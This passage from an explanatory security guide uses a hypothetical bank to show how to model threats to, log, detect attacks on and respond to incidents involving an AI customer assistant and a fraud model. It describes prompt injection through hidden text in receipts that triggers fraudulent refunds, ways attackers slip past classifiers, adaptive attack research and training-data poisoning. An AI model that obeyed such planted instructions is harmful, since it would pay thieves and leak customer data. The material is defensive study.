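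Published methods for this work have gaps. For *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched the literature in June 2025 and kept eight of 337 candidate papers after screening. They tried three published methods on a real system at a small company. The system uses a language model on Microsoft's cloud to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and write market reports, so it takes in outsiders' text much as the bank's assistant does.

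The first method, the AI-as-a-Service Framework, builds on STRIDE, a long-standing Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat. The second, ADMIn, covers attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third, ThreatFinderAI, is a software tool that draws on MITRE ATLAS and other catalogues. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists ten main risks to language-model applications. The researchers compared the results with this list, and nine of the risks applied to this system.

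The STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, even though the system is built to read email from outsiders. The other two methods found it in all four AI-assisted steps. All three found risks of data disclosure, poisoning and overuse of computing resources. None found any risks in the remaining five categories: the supply chain, careless handling of the model's output, system prompt leakage, misinformation, and "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than it should have). A bank that relied on one of these methods could learn that a receipt may contain instructions for the assistant, but still not ask why the assistant can send money to any card.

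The researchers studied one system and decided for themselves which threats matched which category. They left out doubtful matches, so the methods may cover slightly more than the results suggest.

Seven of the company's developers then read a report of the results and rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven measures, including expected effort, but the developers hadn't applied any of the methods themselves, so their effort ratings are guesses. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers wanted templates, brief training, clear ownership, and a connection to their existing ticket system.

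The bank could add a few questions to the ticket engineers file before changing an AI system. What text from outsiders will it read? What can it do without a person's approval, and with whose account? Which outside components does it need? What happens to its output? The last three questions cover risks that all three methods missed.

### Two rows of the AI Defense Matrix

Unlike the threat map, which starts from attacks, the *AI Defense Matrix* (Zeltser and Yu, 2026) starts from defences, so it can reveal gaps that no imagined attack has exposed. The May 2026 version has 48 cells, one for each combination of eight asset classes and six NIST functions. Three are marked "generic", meaning that ordinary measures are enough. They cover incident response for the containers (packaged programs) that run AI software, restoring the underlying platform, and switching to a spare network connection.

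Some of the other 45 cells contain familiar measures, such as revoking credentials and controlling access to data, so they don't necessarily all need new kinds of control. The grid also leaves out assets that ordinary security already covers, which keeps the number of generic cells low. The grid therefore doesn't contradict Gartner's claim that most AI risks need no new set of controls.

A team marks each cell as covered, partial or absent. The bank's entries for two rows might look like this:

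| Function | Run-time data (assistant) | Training data (fraud model) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Partial. Help pages have an editor, but nobody has decided how long to keep conversations | Partial. Nobody approves which payments go into training |
| Identify | Partial. The bank lists its help pages but hasn't checked what else the search index can reach | Covered. The data scientists record which tables each version learned from |
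| Protect | Partial. Fourteen of 20 test receipts got past the filter; the refund rule limits the damage | Covered. Only the training pipeline and two data scientists can change the records |
| Detect | Absent. Nothing records what the assistant reads | Partial. A monthly accuracy check would miss a small poisoned pattern |
| Respond | Partial. Engineers can stop the whole assistant but not one conversation | Absent. Nobody can keep suspect payments out of the next training round |
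| Recover | Covered. The bank backs up the search index | Absent. The bank keeps old models but no dated copies of the data |

Three of these 12 cells are covered, six are partial and three are absent. Before the receipt test, the CISO would have marked "Protect" as covered for the assistant because the bank had a filter. A team that fills in the grid from memory will make the same mistake in other cells.

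The fraud model's gaps are in response and recovery, which the bank can improve by saving a dated copy of the training data each month. For the assistant, the bank first needs to fill the "Detect" cell, which requires logs. Zeltser has since renamed two of the eight rows, so the bank should note which version it used before comparing this year's answers with next year's.

### What to log, layer by layer

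The practice log that the analysts used in training had one line per step. A complete record has more layers. For the $180 refund in that exercise, it might contain the following:

| Layer | What to record | The $180 refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User and session | Customer, conversation number, time, channel | Customer 20881, conversation 7714, 09:14:02, email |
| Prompt | The customer's words, the version of the standing prompt, and the model's reply | A question about a parcel; standing prompt 31 |
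| Retrieved documents | Name and version, with the full text of anything from outside | Help page on refunds, version 12; the whole receipt |
| Model | Exact version and settings | The September version; low randomness |
| Tool calls | Each tool, its arguments and the result | Refund, $180, card ending 4471, approved |
| Policy decisions | Each filter or rule that ran, its version and its verdict | Email filter: passed. No rule on the card |
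| Credentials | The account and its permissions at that moment, never the secret key | Refund account, limit $200 |

The log should keep the receipt's text exactly as the model received it. A picture of the page would not be enough, because the instruction is white text on a white background and a reader would not see it. For the bank's own help pages, the log can record just the name and version number, as long as someone keeps the old versions.

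The layers come from different programs. VentureBeat lists model gateways, agent runtimes, retrieval systems and policy engines among the sources, and notes that much of the data crosses product boundaries. Every program therefore has to record the same number for a given conversation. Otherwise the analyst can only match a refund in one system to a receipt in another by time, even though two or three other conversations start every second.

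The bank should also record changes to the system around the assistant. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) argues that investigators need both the technical record and the organisational context, such as design changes, documented safeguards and who approved what. For example, if someone raised the refund limit the day before a series of losses, the analyst will want to see that change alongside the losses.

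The bank should log every score from the fraud model with the model version, the payment details used to calculate it, and the decision. These entries must be searchable across cards, because a gang copying the model may send only four payments from each card.

### Storage is cheap, and the other choices are harder

If an average conversation record takes 8 KB, the assistant's 200,000 messages a day produce 1.6 GB, or 144 GB over 90 days. If one message in 20 also has a 500 KB receipt attached, that adds 5 GB a day and brings the 90-day total to 594 GB. At an assumed price of three cents per gigabyte a month, the bank would pay less than $20 a month to store it all.

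A SIEM may cost much more than that for each gigabyte it takes in. The bank can send it only the short fields and keep the full text in cheaper storage, linking the two. Even so, most of the $60,000 the engineer requested in the earlier example would pay for people to connect the systems, decide who may read the records, and check that the logging works.

The conversations contain names, addresses and other details customers mention, such as an illness that made them cancel a trip. Privacy staff may want the software to blank out all card numbers, but that would also remove the clue in the refund case, that 4471 appeared only in the receipt. The software could instead replace each card number with a code that stays the same wherever that card appears. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that identify people in this kind of data.

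Engineers may also find that their logging tools omit the text of prompts and replies. According to OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, standard conventions avoid capturing this text by default because it is sensitive, though anyone investigating a bad answer usually has to read it. The bank should decide deliberately whether to record the text, or it may discover during an incident that its logs from the past three months contain only word counts.

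Keeping logs for 90 days would cover most disputed refunds, since customers tend to notice missing money within a statement or two. It wouldn't cover the poisoning example, in which criminals started in March and the bank found out in November. A longer period helps investigators, but it also gives a thief who gets into the log more to steal. The bank could delete the assistant's text after 90 days, keep the short fields for a year, and keep each copy of the training data for as long as it keeps any model trained on it.

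Analysts could see the short fields at any time but would need an incident number to open the text, and the system would record who opened it. The assistant's own account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them, because an attacker who controls the assistant could otherwise use it to remove evidence of the attack.

### What a customer of a hosted model cannot log

The bank's software assembles everything it sends to the provider and receives every reply, so the bank can log both. It can't log what happens in between, including any filters the provider runs or instructions it adds. It also can't log web pages that the provider's own servers fetch, as happened with ShadowLeak. Nor can it see a gang practising the same attack on the provider's other customers.

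When a bought product includes AI features, the bank may not have the prompts, because the supplier's software writes them. The bank gets only the records the supplier chooses to export, so before signing the contract it should ask which records it can have, how quickly it can get them, and how long the supplier keeps them.

People will still report some problems that the logs don't show. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The study covered production incidents of all kinds, so the figure isn't a detection rate for attacks. But it is a good reason to make the log searchable by customer and date, so that staff can start an investigation from a complaint.

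### Shared formats, still unfinished

If every program uses different names for the same fields, analysts have to translate before they can search. Two open projects are trying to prevent this. OpenTelemetry defines how software records its own operations, and its generative-AI conventions give standard names to fields such as the model requested and the tool called. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) standardizes field names for the security events that a SIEM collects.

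According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 of OpenTelemetry's conventions added details of tool calls, version 1.39 covered the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools), and version 1.40 added retrieval. The project has since moved the conventions to a separate location. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they still had "Development" status there and no official release as of 21 August 2026.

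Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, but existing software keeps using the older names by default, according to *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. A search for the new name could therefore return nothing even though the data are there. The bank should store the version of the conventions with each record and keep its own list of which names mean the same thing.

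OCSF added AI support in version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, as AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, a reference page for the schema, shows only two new items, which attach to existing types of event. One describes the model, and the other describes the communication, such as its protocol, roles and session. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* uses this approach for agents by recording a tool call as API activity, a type of event that security tools already handle. The bank would still have to decide where to record the version of a help page or a filter's result.

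AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to ratify OCSF as an international standard by June 2026, but it was still a draft in late August. The UK, Amazon and Cisco proposed a tenth revision, according to ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026), and another ITU listing (2026) shows a Russian paper on "critical issues" in the text. Microsoft has a separate schema for agent events in Sentinel, its SIEM. The bank needn't wait for a common standard, because it can rename fields later but can't recover a receipt it never recorded.

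These formats meet part of a request that Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft made in 2020. They asked developers to identify the "high impact activities" in their systems and send records of them to the SIEM, and they asked analysts to share detection logic in a common form. They also recommended carrying out the attacks that the organisation fears and checking that the logged events can be traced back to those attacks.

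No format can do that for the bank, but the bank could rerun the 20 receipts in a test copy with the new logging switched on, then give an analyst only the number of one refund request. From that number, she should be able to find the receipt, the hidden sentence, the filter that let it through and the model version. If she can't, the engineers can add the missing field before anyone writes a detection rule that depends on it.

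## How can attacks on AI systems be detected?

Once an analyst can trace a refund to the receipt that caused it, the bank can have software look for such refunds automatically. Attacks on models are rarely as easy to describe in advance as the clerk's impossible journey, so the bank has to combine several weaker signals, most of which honest customers also trigger. Only 16 per cent of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to AI agents, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

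### What the assistant's activity can reveal

A prompt-injection classifier is a second model that reads each message or attachment and scores how likely it is to contain an instruction aimed at the assistant. Another classifier can check the assistant's replies for data such as other customers' card numbers. Classifiers can recognise a familiar attack in new wording, but they tend to miss instructions that read like ordinary business, such as those in the EchoLeak email. Natanzi and Tang write that attackers also change formatting, characters or language to get past classifiers. They recommend normalising text first, or converting it to one standard form.

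The classifier also has to check everything the assistant reads. SC Media's *Artificial Intelligence* page reported in August 2026 that speakers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, had turned error logs into indirect prompt injections. A classifier that checks only customers' emails would miss an instruction that arrives in a log.

Attacks are often easier to detect in tool calls than in text, because a thief who wants a refund has to make the assistant request one. The assistant has no reason to change a customer's address, so any attempt should trigger an alert. Dehghantanha proposes tracking an agent's "out-of-role action rate", which a team can calculate from the agent's logs. But requesting refunds is part of the assistant's role, so a rule for catching fraudulent ones has to check details such as the card and the amount. Tool-call rules miss attacks that need no tool, such as getting the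 assistant to tell a customer that a fraudulent shop is safe.

Decoy data are records that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The bank could put an invented customer and account number among internal files that the assistant should never open. If the assistant retrieves that record or includes the number in a reply, something has gone wrong. False alarms are rare because honest customers don't ask about someone who doesn't exist. The alert should fire when the assistant reads the record as well as when the number leaves the bank, since the model may output the number in a disguised form. Decoys miss any attack that doesn't touch them, such as fraudulent refunds.

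The servers that run the assistant need to contact only a few addresses, such as the model provider and the refund system. An alert on any other connection is worth having because it may catch stolen data on its way out. Such an alert would not have caught EchoLeak, where the data left through an approved service, or ShadowLeak, where it left from the provider's own servers.

### What the models can reveal

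To catch a gang copying the fraud model, as in the earlier example of 400 payments on 100 cards, the bank could look for groups of cards that share a device or merchant, have an unusual number of declined payments, and try amounts that converge on a limit. A patient gang with unconnected cards could stay under any threshold, though copying the model would take longer and the bank might retrain it in the meantime. Some honest behaviour looks similar, such as when a customer who isn't sure of her balance tries $90, then $70, then $50.

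An integrity check compares a file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with the fingerprint the bank recorded when it approved the file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check catches an intruder who replaces the fraud model with an altered copy, as long as he can't also replace the recorded fingerprint. It doesn't catch poisoning, because a poisoned model has already learned from the bad data by the time the bank approves it. The bank also can't fingerprint the hosted model, because it never receives the file.

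For the hosted model, the bank can test behaviour instead. Every night, software could send the same 100 questions to a test copy of the assistant, some with harmless injected instructions, and compare the results with earlier nights. It would need to ask each question many times because the answers vary. If a test instruction normally succeeds once in 50 attempts but one night succeeds 12 times in 50, something has changed, perhaps the provider's model, the standing prompt or a help page. The test can't show which of these changed or whether anyone meant harm. It also won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the questions contains the trigger.

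### A rule for the refund tool

The refund software now rejects any refund to a card other than the one that paid. The bank still wants to know when the assistant asks for one, because the request shows that somebody's instruction got through to the model. A detection rule could look like this:

```
WHEN the assistant requests a refund:
    paid_card   = the card that paid for the order
    refund_card = the card named in the request

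    IF refund_card is not paid_card:
        IF refund_card appears in a document from outside
           AND the customer never typed it:
               raise a HIGH alert
        OTHERWISE:
               raise a LOW alert

        attach the conversation number, the document
        and the refund system's decision
```

In the $180 example from the analysts' training, the card ending 4471 was not used to pay for the order and appeared only in the receipt, so the rule would raise a high alert. The rule also works if the logs contain codes instead of card numbers. The low alert covers cases where the software can't find the number in the document, for instance because the receipt is a poor scan.

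In ATLAS, the high alert corresponds to the indirect form of the technique LLM Prompt Injection, AML.T0051.001, because an outsider's document supplied the card number. The analyst can use this label to find case studies of similar attacks. But the bank shouldn't record the whole technique as covered, because the rule checks only refunds. The rule also misses a customer who persuades the assistant to refund his own card for goods he has kept, and it raises a false alarm when an honest customer attaches a form with her new card number.

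### Why an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms

Suppose 20 of the assistant's 200,000 daily messages are hostile, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would catch 18 attacks and flag about 2,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. At five minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take analysts 168 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

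This is the base-rate problem. Harmless messages outnumber hostile ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than real ones. Improving the catch rate from 90 to 100 per cent would add two real alerts a day and remove no false ones.

The bank gets further by also requiring an unusual tool call. Suppose that condition holds for 80 per cent of hostile messages and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the classifier's:

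| Condition for an alert | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier flags the message | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Unusual tool call | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Both | 14.4 | 10 | 59% |

Analysts could check 24 alerts in about two hours, but the bank now misses five or six attacks a day instead of two.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may be optimistic. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a full set of defences wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of legitimate retrieved documents, mostly because their wording resembled instructions. At that rate the bank would get about 11,400 false alerts a day. The rate also depends heavily on the text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several classifiers on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of prompts with one such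 word and 10.6 per cent of those with three, while ShieldGemma flagged none. Yet *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for general unsafe-content filters, found that ShieldGemma models blocked large amounts of safe material. A bank therefore has to measure the rate on its own customers' messages.

### When the two errors are related

The drop from 2,000 false alerts to ten assumes the two conditions are independent, so that a harmless message that triggers one is no more likely than any other to trigger the second. This is doubtful because the same harmless content can trigger both. For example, a customer returning a coat may attach the shop's form, which reads "to receive your refund, credit the following card". The wording triggers the classifier, and the new card makes the refund request unusual.

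Correlated errors could greatly increase the number of false alerts. Of the 1,000 harmless messages a day with an unusual tool call, the classifier would flag ten if the errors were independent. If a fifth of those messages came with a form like the coat shop's, it would flag 200, and only about 7 per cent of alerts would be real. In the worst case it would flag all 1,000. The number of attacks caught would change little. The classifier misses two of the 20 attacks and the tool condition misses four, so between 14 and 16 meet both conditions, depending on how much the misses overlap.

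An alert that requires an unusual tool call also misses attacks that work through the assistant's answers, as EchoLeak did. If the model ignores a hostile receipt, there is no tool call either, so the bank wouldn't learn of the attempt.

For that reason the bank should keep the classifier's scores even when they don't raise an alert. With about 2,000 false flags on a normal day, the total would seldom vary by more than 100 by chance. If criminals sent 1,000 poisoned receipts, the 900 extra flags would be obvious, but 18 extra flags would not be unless the bank grouped them by shop and found that they were all for the same one.

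### What happens when attackers adapt

A 90 per cent catch rate means that a classifier caught 90 per cent of the attacks in a particular test. Many published tests use a fixed list of attacks, but a criminal whose message fails can change it and try again.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original evaluations of most defences had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence marks text so that the model can distinguish which parts to trust. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

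Other results show the same pattern, but less extreme. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences for a small model. Across the defences, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 points.

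The newest models resist prompt injection much better, though not completely. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team had cooperating AI agents attack seven models in 100 invented scenarios. The most robust, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87 per cent of scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts and 66 per cent when they had up to 320. Three models whose weights anyone can download resisted in 5 per cent or fewer, even at 150 attempts. Gemini 4 Argon withstood nearly all attacks by weaker models, so a good result today may not last once criminals have stronger models to attack with.

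Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate classifiers in their main tests, so these numbers measure the models alone, not a bank's whole defence. The injected instructions were also for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and a model that follows one of those might still refuse an instruction that looks like theft.

Even a gang after $200 refunds might go to such trouble. It may lack the computing power that Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed their attacker had, and every attempt on the live assistant leaves a record that the bank could notice. But 320 attempts are few among 200,000 daily messages, and the gang can rehearse against the same hosted model through its own account with the provider. If rehearsal cut the classifier's catch rate from 90 to 10 per cent, the bank would catch two attacks a day and still have 2,000 false alarms.

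Limits on what the model may do hold up better because they don't depend on recognising the attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to make models reveal planted secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each reply before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Code suits that task because it can be given the exact secrets to look for, but it can't be given a list of every sentence that would mislead a customer.

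The refund restriction is a limit of this sort, and the bank should treat classifiers as one signal alongside it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that additional signals help most when they work by different mechanisms and use facts that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. The bank's detection rule fits that description because a thief still needs the money to reach his card, however he rewords his instruction.

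### Poisoning or drift in the fraud model?

Drift is a loss of accuracy caused by changes in the world since training, such as customers starting to buy from a new kind of shop. Poisoning can look exactly the same. In both cases the model approves more stolen-card payments than before, and the bank finds out weeks later when cardholders dispute them.

A small poisoned pattern is hard to see in monthly totals. Suppose thieves attempt 3,000 stolen-card payments in a month, and a fraud model normally declines 2,400 of them, or 80 per cent. Poisoning makes the model approve all 40 attempts at one merchant, where it would otherwise have declined about 32. The overall rate falls to 79 per cent, a change that could easily be chance.

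If the data scientists break the total down by merchant, the one with 40 attempts and no refusals will stand out. They will also find some false leads. If 900 other merchants each had three stolen-card payments, the model would have approved all three at about seven of them by chance.

Drift usually involves many unconnected customers, whereas poisoning has to benefit somebody in particular. If the data scientists suspect poisoning, they can test for it by retraining the model without the suspect records. Say 60 accounts opened since March made most of the payments that resemble the thefts. The data scientists train one copy of the model on all the data and another on everything except those accounts' records. If only the second copy declines the thefts, the 60 accounts taught the model to approve them.

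Even that doesn't prove intent, because 60 honest customers of a new shop could have the same effect. The bank then has to check whether the accounts share a device, an address or a source of money, which its fraud investigators already know how to do.

The bank can also catch some problems by having each new version score the same set of old payments, including known thefts, before it goes live. Natanzi and Tang list such held-out tests among the defences against people who can influence training data, and say the tests should be private. A criminal who knew the set could poison the training data without changing those payments' scores. A fixed set also can't reveal new patterns of theft.

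### Buying a product, using the provider's monitoring, or writing rules

The bank can buy a product made for AI security, switch on its model provider's monitoring, or write rules for the SIEM it already runs. They see different things:

| Option | What it can see | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-specific product | Prompts, documents and replies that pass through it | Ready-made classifiers that the vendor updates | Another supplier may read customers' messages, and it doesn't know which card paid |
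| Provider's monitoring | Traffic to that provider's models | Little to install; the provider sees attacks on many customers | It doesn't cover the fraud model, and the provider chooses what to report |
| SIEM rules | Whatever the bank logs | Can compare a request with the bank's own records | The bank has to write and maintain them, and they judge free text poorly |

Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* listed 17 products on 20 November 2026, five of them with an open-source edition. The options overlap. For example, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails is a cloud provider's service, but it also works with models from elsewhere. These products filter text going into or out of a language model, so they don't protect the bank's fraud model.

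For refunds, the SIEM rule is the best place to start, because only the bank knows which card paid for which order. The provider's classifier is worth adding if it is cheap to switch on and its scores reach the SIEM. A separate product is worth buying only if it catches attacks the other two miss, most likely those that produce bad answers rather than bad refunds.

Many companies seem to prefer tools from their current suppliers. In a survey of 1,042 security and IT professionals for the security vendor Check Point, reported by TechInformed, 37 per cent said they would invest mainly in consolidating on existing platforms, while 20 per cent favoured specialist AI tools. Only 17 per cent had broadly deployed controls that check an AI application's inputs, outputs and tool use as it runs.

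### What independent tests exist

There is little independent evidence on these products. NSS Labs (2026), a product-testing company, said in March that nobody had yet validated AI guardrails through standardised independent testing.

SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* describes an August test of 12 web-application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites. Vendors increasingly claim that these products also protect AI applications. Nine scored 100 per cent against prompt injection, and the lowest scored 35 per cent. Every product faced the same attacks, so the scores don't show how well any of them would stop an attacker who adapts to its defences.

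Users are less impressed with their web firewalls. In the Check Point survey, only 22 per cent rated them effective against prompt injection, and 71 per cent reported more false positives. These are opinions, and the respondents may have had older or poorly configured products, but they were judging performance on live traffic.

SecureIQLab found that false-alarm rates varied widely between products. Given the same 1,452 harmless web requests, four products flagged none and one flagged 275, or 18.9 per cent. The AI part of the test had only 35 harmless cases, so a product that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent in use, which would mean 16,000 false alerts a day at the bank.

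A test of products made specifically for AI should be more useful. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes 32 scenarios, eight of which check for false alarms on inputs such as quoted malicious text and messages in several languages. Products lose marks if they block an attack without raising an alert, which matters to a SOC that needs to investigate. AMTSO, which sets standards for security tests, gave 20 July as the publication date in its listing, *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), but the results don't appear to be public.

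In April, NSS Labs published a test method in which vendors don't see all the test cases in advance. Its results don't appear to be public either. The company developed its guidance for buyers with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, all of which have products on Agent Security Index's list. These vendors know the technology well, but buyers should know that they helped choose the questions.

In the meantime, the bank can run its own trial. It would have a candidate product scan a copy of the assistant's traffic for two weeks without blocking anything. On 10,000 messages that staff have confirmed are harmless, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 100 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. The bank would then give an authorised tester several days to adapt attacks to the product. It would count the attempts before one got through and check whether the refund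 rule still raised an alert for that attack.

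## How does incident response change when an AI system is involved?

Once a detection rule raises an alert about the assistant, the analyst follows much the same steps as she did for the clerk's stolen password. She works out what happened, saves the evidence, stops the damage, removes the cause, restores the service and tells the people affected. An AI system makes this harder because it can do damage when nobody is attacking it, and because the cause may be in text or weights she can't simply delete.

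The bank's assistant also works fast, answering about 125,000 messages in 15 hours. CISOs in the Trellix survey said an insider incident takes about that long to handle, seven hours to detect and another eight to respond to, Pogorelec reports. In the same survey, 79 per cent said AI makes such incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. These are estimates, mostly about incidents that people caused.

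### What the published guides cover

The standard incident response guide, by Nelson and colleagues at NIST, no longer explains how to carry out each step. They decided that the details change too often, and differ too much between organisations, to cover in one fixed document. The guide helps the bank assign responsibilities and use the same terms as its suppliers, but it doesn't specify what an analyst should switch off while refunds are going out.

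The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, covers more of that detail in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which deals only with what is different about AI. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff with no deep knowledge of generative AI. Its examples include the EchoLeak attack and an incident that involved no attack, in which an Air Canada chatbot misled a customer. The AI collaboration playbook from the US cybersecurity agency CISA is mainly about how companies can voluntarily share information with the government and one another.

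| Guide | Most useful for | What the bank has to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nelson and colleagues | Definitions, and who is responsible for what | The steps themselves |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Evidence to save, and containment for each type of system | Names, times and authority to act |
| OWASP | Telling an AI incident from an ordinary one, layer by layer | The layers of its own two systems |
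| CISA's playbook | Sharing information with outsiders | What its contracts and privacy rules allow it to share |

NIST hasn't settled how much new guidance AI needs. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (*AI Incident Management*, 2026) asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different. They planned two pieces of work, one on attacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction. Nelson (*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, 2026) asked in his slides which real incidents would justify changing his guide. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, presents its framework as an extension of organisations' existing response capabilities. The bank can likewise add a few pages on AI to its existing plan.

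Response plans do need updating for AI systems, though. In an abstract for the same workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their response plans. Saul runs a team that helps customers with incidents, so he sees many of them but also benefits from demand for that help.

Experts seem to regard incident response playbooks as cost-effective, but not as the field's biggest need. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to identify and rank ways of improving AI security. For cost-effectiveness, an open hub of trusted tools and guidance came first, specifications for testing AI systems by attacking them came second, and incident response frameworks and playbooks came third. Playbooks didn't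 make the top ten for importance.

Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells such attack testing and helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. They disclosed these interests, and the research organisation RAND assigned reviewers with no financial stake to check the paper. The conflict of interest matters most for the item ranked second. They didn't list the hub or the playbooks among the recommendations that could help either company. The experts were ranking priorities for the whole field, including AI laboratories, so a bank can't use their list to work out how much to spend.

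### Attack, fault or misuse?

Analysts have always had to distinguish attacks from faults, since a server may stop because of an intruder or a broken disk. An AI system can go wrong in more ways without an intruder. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sorts AI incidents into attacks on the AI, misuse of the AI or its data, and malfunctions. All three can produce the same log entry, such as a refund.

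Organisations draw the boundaries between types of incident differently. Google's Kumakaw, in *Expect the unexpected*, separates cybersecurity incidents, which affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. A refund that the assistant pays because of a hidden instruction is both. If the bank had a separate team for each type, each team might leave the incident to the other.

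Faults have been far more common than attacks in public reports of AI incidents. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95 per cent were unintentional. This is a good reason not to assume an attack, but the figure can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is in an incident involving the bank's assistant. The incidents predate assistants that pay refunds, and a successful attack is less likely than a public blunder to be reported in the newspapers.

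A strict definition of "incident" can slow the response. Suppose a provider updates the model behind a bank's assistant overnight, and the assistant starts refunding customers twice. The bank is losing money, but nobody has acted without lawful authority, so this is arguably an adverse event and not an incident under the legal definition that Nelson and colleagues adopt. An analyst who applied the definition literally could close the ticket while the refunds continued.

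The bank should therefore declare an incident based on the harm and work out the cause afterwards. Brennen warns that finding the cause can take weeks and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system in the meantime. The cause still matters later because an attack may call for blocking a sender and contacting the police, while a bad update calls for restoring the old version.

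The bank also has to decide what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, along with whether to count near misses. If the bank alerts a senior manager only when an incident costs more than $5,000, she would hear about 40 refunds of $180 if they were counted as one $7,200 incident, but not if they were counted separately. It makes sense to group refunds that share a cause, and to record the requests that the refund rule blocks, because they show that somebody is trying to get improper refunds.

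### Saving evidence that may disappear

Analysts already copy logs and disks before they change anything. An AI system adds evidence that can be lost during normal operation. The assistant's stored memory changes with new conversations, the search index changes when somebody edits a help page, and the provider may retire a model version.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping the prompts, the settings and the model's raw output, which the bank's new logs already record. It also recommends copying the search index and the model's weights. The bank can copy its fraud model, but for the assistant it can only record the exact version and ask the provider to keep that version available and save the provider's own records. The bank should ask on the first day, since the provider may delete records on a schedule.

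The coalition advises making these copies before containment. That is the right order for those of its containment measures that destroy evidence, such as resetting an assistant's memory or purging its conversation history. But if thieves are getting four $180 refunds a minute, the bank loses $7,200 during ten minutes of copying. The analyst should first record the assistant's permissions and withdraw the one for refunds, which stops the payments without erasing anything. She can then make the copies before clearing the memory.

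According to Brennen, response plans should cover when to watch an intruder and when to stop one. Watching an ordinary break-in usually means accepting some risk. Withdrawing the permission also lets analysts see what the thieves try next without losing money, because the assistant can keep reading emails and requesting refunds that the refund system refuses. The analysts still have to check that the assistant isn't leaking data in its replies.

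Any AI tool that analysts use to summarise the suspicious emails will read the hidden instruction too, so the coalition suggests running such tools in an isolated environment. The tools also shouldn't be able to close tickets or change permissions.

### Containing an agent without switching everything off

Since switching off the assistant would affect every customer who writes in, the bank needs smaller measures as well:

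| Measure | What it stops | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw the refund permission | New refunds | Queued refunds, wrong answers, leaks |
| Revoke the assistant's credentials | Everything it does through that account | Honest customers can't check their orders either |
| Isolate a document source, such as attachments | Instructions that arrive that way | The same words typed into an email |
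| Go back to an older model | Faults that came with the new version | Most prompt injection, and any poisoning older than that version |
| Give refunds to people | Automatic payment | A queue, and staff whom thieves can also deceive |

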